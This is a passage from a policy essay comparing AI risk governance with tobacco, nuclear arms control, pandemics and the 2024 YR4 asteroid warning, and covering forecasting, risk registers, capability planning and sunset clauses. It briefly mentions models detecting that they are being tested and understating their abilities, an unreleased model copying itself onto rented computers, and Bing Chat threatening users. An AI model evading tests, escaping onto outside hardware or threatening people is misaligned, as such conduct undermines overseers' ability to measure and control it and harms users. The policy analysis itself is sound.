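DuPont, which stood to gain from limits on CFCs, is the closest parallel to an AI company that asks for safety rules. But DuPont had replacements to sell, whereas Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have warned about the product they are still developing. They may gain in other ways, since rules can burden smaller rivals and calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

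Companies in other industries have hidden what they knew about the harm their products cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, describes how tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The report avoids attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety rules for themselves.

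However, a company can warn about extinction and keep quiet about a fault in its current model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. It also quotes legal advice that companies be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Leaders therefore have most reason to trust specific claims that outsiders have tested, as Britain's institute did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warnings from people who lose money by giving them, as Jacob Coxon did.

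### A rival that may not stop

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. On this evidence, China is unlikely to accept limits on AI that the United States designs while it is ahead. Trump has said he does not want limits because the United States is ahead.

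The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on weapons inspections. Governments built the bombs, and inspectors could look for uranium by its radioactivity. Private companies build AI models, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because few companies can make them, but they are harder to detect. Hatz also notes that governments have no shared view of the danger from AI, whereas Hiroshima gave them one about nuclear weapons in 1945. China did join the ozone treaty, but it received payments, and the chemicals covered had little military value.

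### Speed and second chances

Delay also did harm in the Covid-19 pandemic, but the virus that SAGE discussed in March 2020 was nearly the same one that had reached Wuhan's hospitals. AI models can gain new abilities while officials are still writing their advice, and experts have misjudged the pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

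A leader who makes a mistake about AI may have no chance to correct it. After Ford's mistake over swine flu, his successors could still do better in the next epidemic. The closest case is the nuclear war that the Gaither panel feared, after which nobody would have revised the policy. But Eisenhower knew what the weapons did, and a war would have begun with somebody's decision, whereas people could lose control of an AI system without anyone choosing to.

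Some AI failures happen on a small scale first. The break-ins of July 2026 gave officials something to investigate before anything worse happened. But a run of minor incidents can also mislead, and Casper and colleagues recall that *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster. Staged commitment works for AI only if the first stage comes before the irreversible step.

### How much evidence to ask for

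Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore extinction probabilities in making policy. They argue that a good record on other forecasts is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect rival. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out to be wrong, so forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates. They also argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept, and that a guess does not qualify. They would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

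A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make the danger worse. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. That argument is persuasive against a ban on publishing models, because many people would lose a great deal, but it is much weaker against a duty to send the government a report.

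Casper and colleagues separate rules about what a company may do with AI from rules about how it goes about its work, such as requirements to register large models, have outsiders assess them and report incidents. They argue that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, European Union law provided for nine in full in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute.

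The usual objection, which David Sacks made to Trump in May 2026, is that reporting leads to control. Casper and colleagues answer that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the reports persuaded people.

The historical argument is less convincing. It relies on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay action. The warning was right in all four cases, so the sample, like Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras, leaves out warnings that proved wrong. In 1976 the doctors who wanted more evidence of swine flu were right, and no company had paid them to ask for it.

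The California report also makes the mistake of leaving out false alarms, but its example of the early internet does not depend on a forecast coming true. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them. The weaknesses remained after the internet became commercial, because by then too much depended on the original design. The lesson is to add protection while a technology is still easy to change, and it holds even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. In the same report, Bommasani and colleagues also discuss seat belts, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and the United States required in new cars from 1968, but they admit that AI will not allow such a long debate.

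### Triggers set in advance: asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have the best-tested system for warning governments about a rare disaster. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 metres across. A month later, the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories around the world, had agreed years earlier to notify the United Nations about any object larger than 10 metres with an impact probability above 1 percent. On 29 January, IAWN issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It put the probability at 1.3 percent, gave the area at risk as a band from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, and estimated that the blast could reach 50 kilometres. IAWN also said that the probability might climb to a couple of tens of percent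 by April but would more likely fall below 1 percent.

The United Nations passed the notice to its member states. A second group, SMPAG, which brings together space agencies to plan missions against asteroids, had proposed in 2016 that each threshold should trigger specific actions. The real asteroid interrupted an SMPAG rehearsal, and the group decided that it was too early to act. IAWN (2025) then committed to notifying governments again if the probability of impact rose above 10 percent, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or fell below 1 percent.

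The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025. New observations cut it to 0.004 percent five days later, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February. A small chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

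The asteroid warning was a false alarm that took up little more than telescope time. The first trigger only required astronomers to tell people about the risk, so nobody had to defend an expensive measure when the probability of impact fell. Three centres calculated the orbit separately and compared their results, so no single agency could exaggerate the risk. But it was an easy test, because the probability never reached the level at which governments would have had to spend money.

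AI has no measurement equivalent to an asteroid's orbit, so companies have instead set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and promised extra safeguards once a model crosses them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Since February 2026, Anthropic's rules have made any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. Models can often detect that they are being tested, so tests may understate what they can do. These problems are worst for triggers that would stop a release. A cruder measurement could be enough for a trigger that only obliges officials to brief the head of government, but the American review window of June 2026 did not include even this briefing requirement.

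### What a risk register leaves out

Britain ranks threats by likelihood and impact in a National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues report that it excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Extinction by AI would meet the likelihood threshold even on the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, or five times the threshold. The obstacles are the two-year limit and the government's decision to class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure, instead of a possible emergency.

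The floor is still higher than the break-even formula suggests. If each of 69 million British lives is worth £1.6 million, the value the transport department used in 2009, losing them all would cost £110 trillion. A 1 in 100,000 annual risk of that loss therefore has an expected cost of £1.1 billion a year, so a cheap precaution against a danger just below the floor could easily be worth buying.

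Officials use risk registers to direct scarce staff and money. Without a minimum likelihood for entries, floods would compete with every imaginable catastrophe, including the one that some people feared particle accelerators would cause. Officials also cannot rank a threat whose likelihood nobody can estimate. But ranking has a poor record even for familiar dangers. Pandemic influenza headed the British register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans based on that ranking did not fit Covid-19.

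### Planning the response instead of the event

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments ask what they would have to be able to do in many different AI disasters, instead of asking which one is most likely. For example, officials can work out today who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down.

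Their method starts with 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. They chose the scenarios to differ as much as possible, because 12 of the 15 scenarios on an American list from the mid-2000s were terrorist attacks, which skewed the government's preparations for years. For each scenario, assessors judge whether a capability would help, whether a government could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, and how effective and harmful it would be.

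So far the team has assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. All but one of the 13 needed advance preparation. Coordination, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, so a government could start there before its experts agree on the odds. Choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis costs almost nothing. American domestic agencies had no plan of this kind in the summer of 2001, and Lutnick had none to follow in June 2026.

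The ratings are the team's own guesses about situations that no government has faced. The method also gives no guidance on when to buy an expensive capability, which is the decision that most needs a head of government. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. If that is right, a government that pays for only half of them may get almost no benefit.

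### A standing scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A second edition followed in February 2026. SAGE gave ministers a single agreed view on Covid-19, whereas Bengio's group sets out where experts differ. Bommasani and colleagues cite its finding that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each. The first edition also describes an "evidence dilemma": measures taken early may prove unnecessary, but waiting may make them impossible.

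The International AI Safety Report goes out of date quickly. The 2025 edition recorded that models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days on their own, but by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because the report presents experts' disagreements honestly, each minister can also pick the forecast that suits existing policy. The larger weakness is that no decision depends on the report. The IPCC's first assessment did not stop George H. W. Bush from refusing climate targets in 1992, while the ozone assessments fed into meetings at which governments could vote to tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

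### Measures that expire

Programs built in response to a false alarm can outlast it. Satellites had disproved the missile gap by September 1961, but by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Other arguments then supported the force, including the growth of the Soviet force, but nobody had made its size depend on the estimate that first justified it. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), by contrast, set the condition for ending its warning on 4 February 2025, while the probability of an impact was still rising.

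An expiry date is the usual remedy, and its record is mixed. After the attacks of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to lapse at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed only in 2020, after further renewals. The expiry date forced Congress to debate each power, but officials who had used the powers for four years were well placed to defend them. Merkel's three-month suspension of old reactors also became permanent before it was due to end.

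What happens by default should depend on the measure. Automatic cuts suited the ozone treaty, but an emergency control such as Lutnick's licence rule disrupts customers every day, so it would be better for it to lapse unless the government renews it and publishes its reasons. An expiry date does give a company a reason to wait instead of fixing the fault. It could also end the control just before a slow-growing danger arrives, so officials would need the power to reimpose it, as Lutnick had when he lifted his rule.
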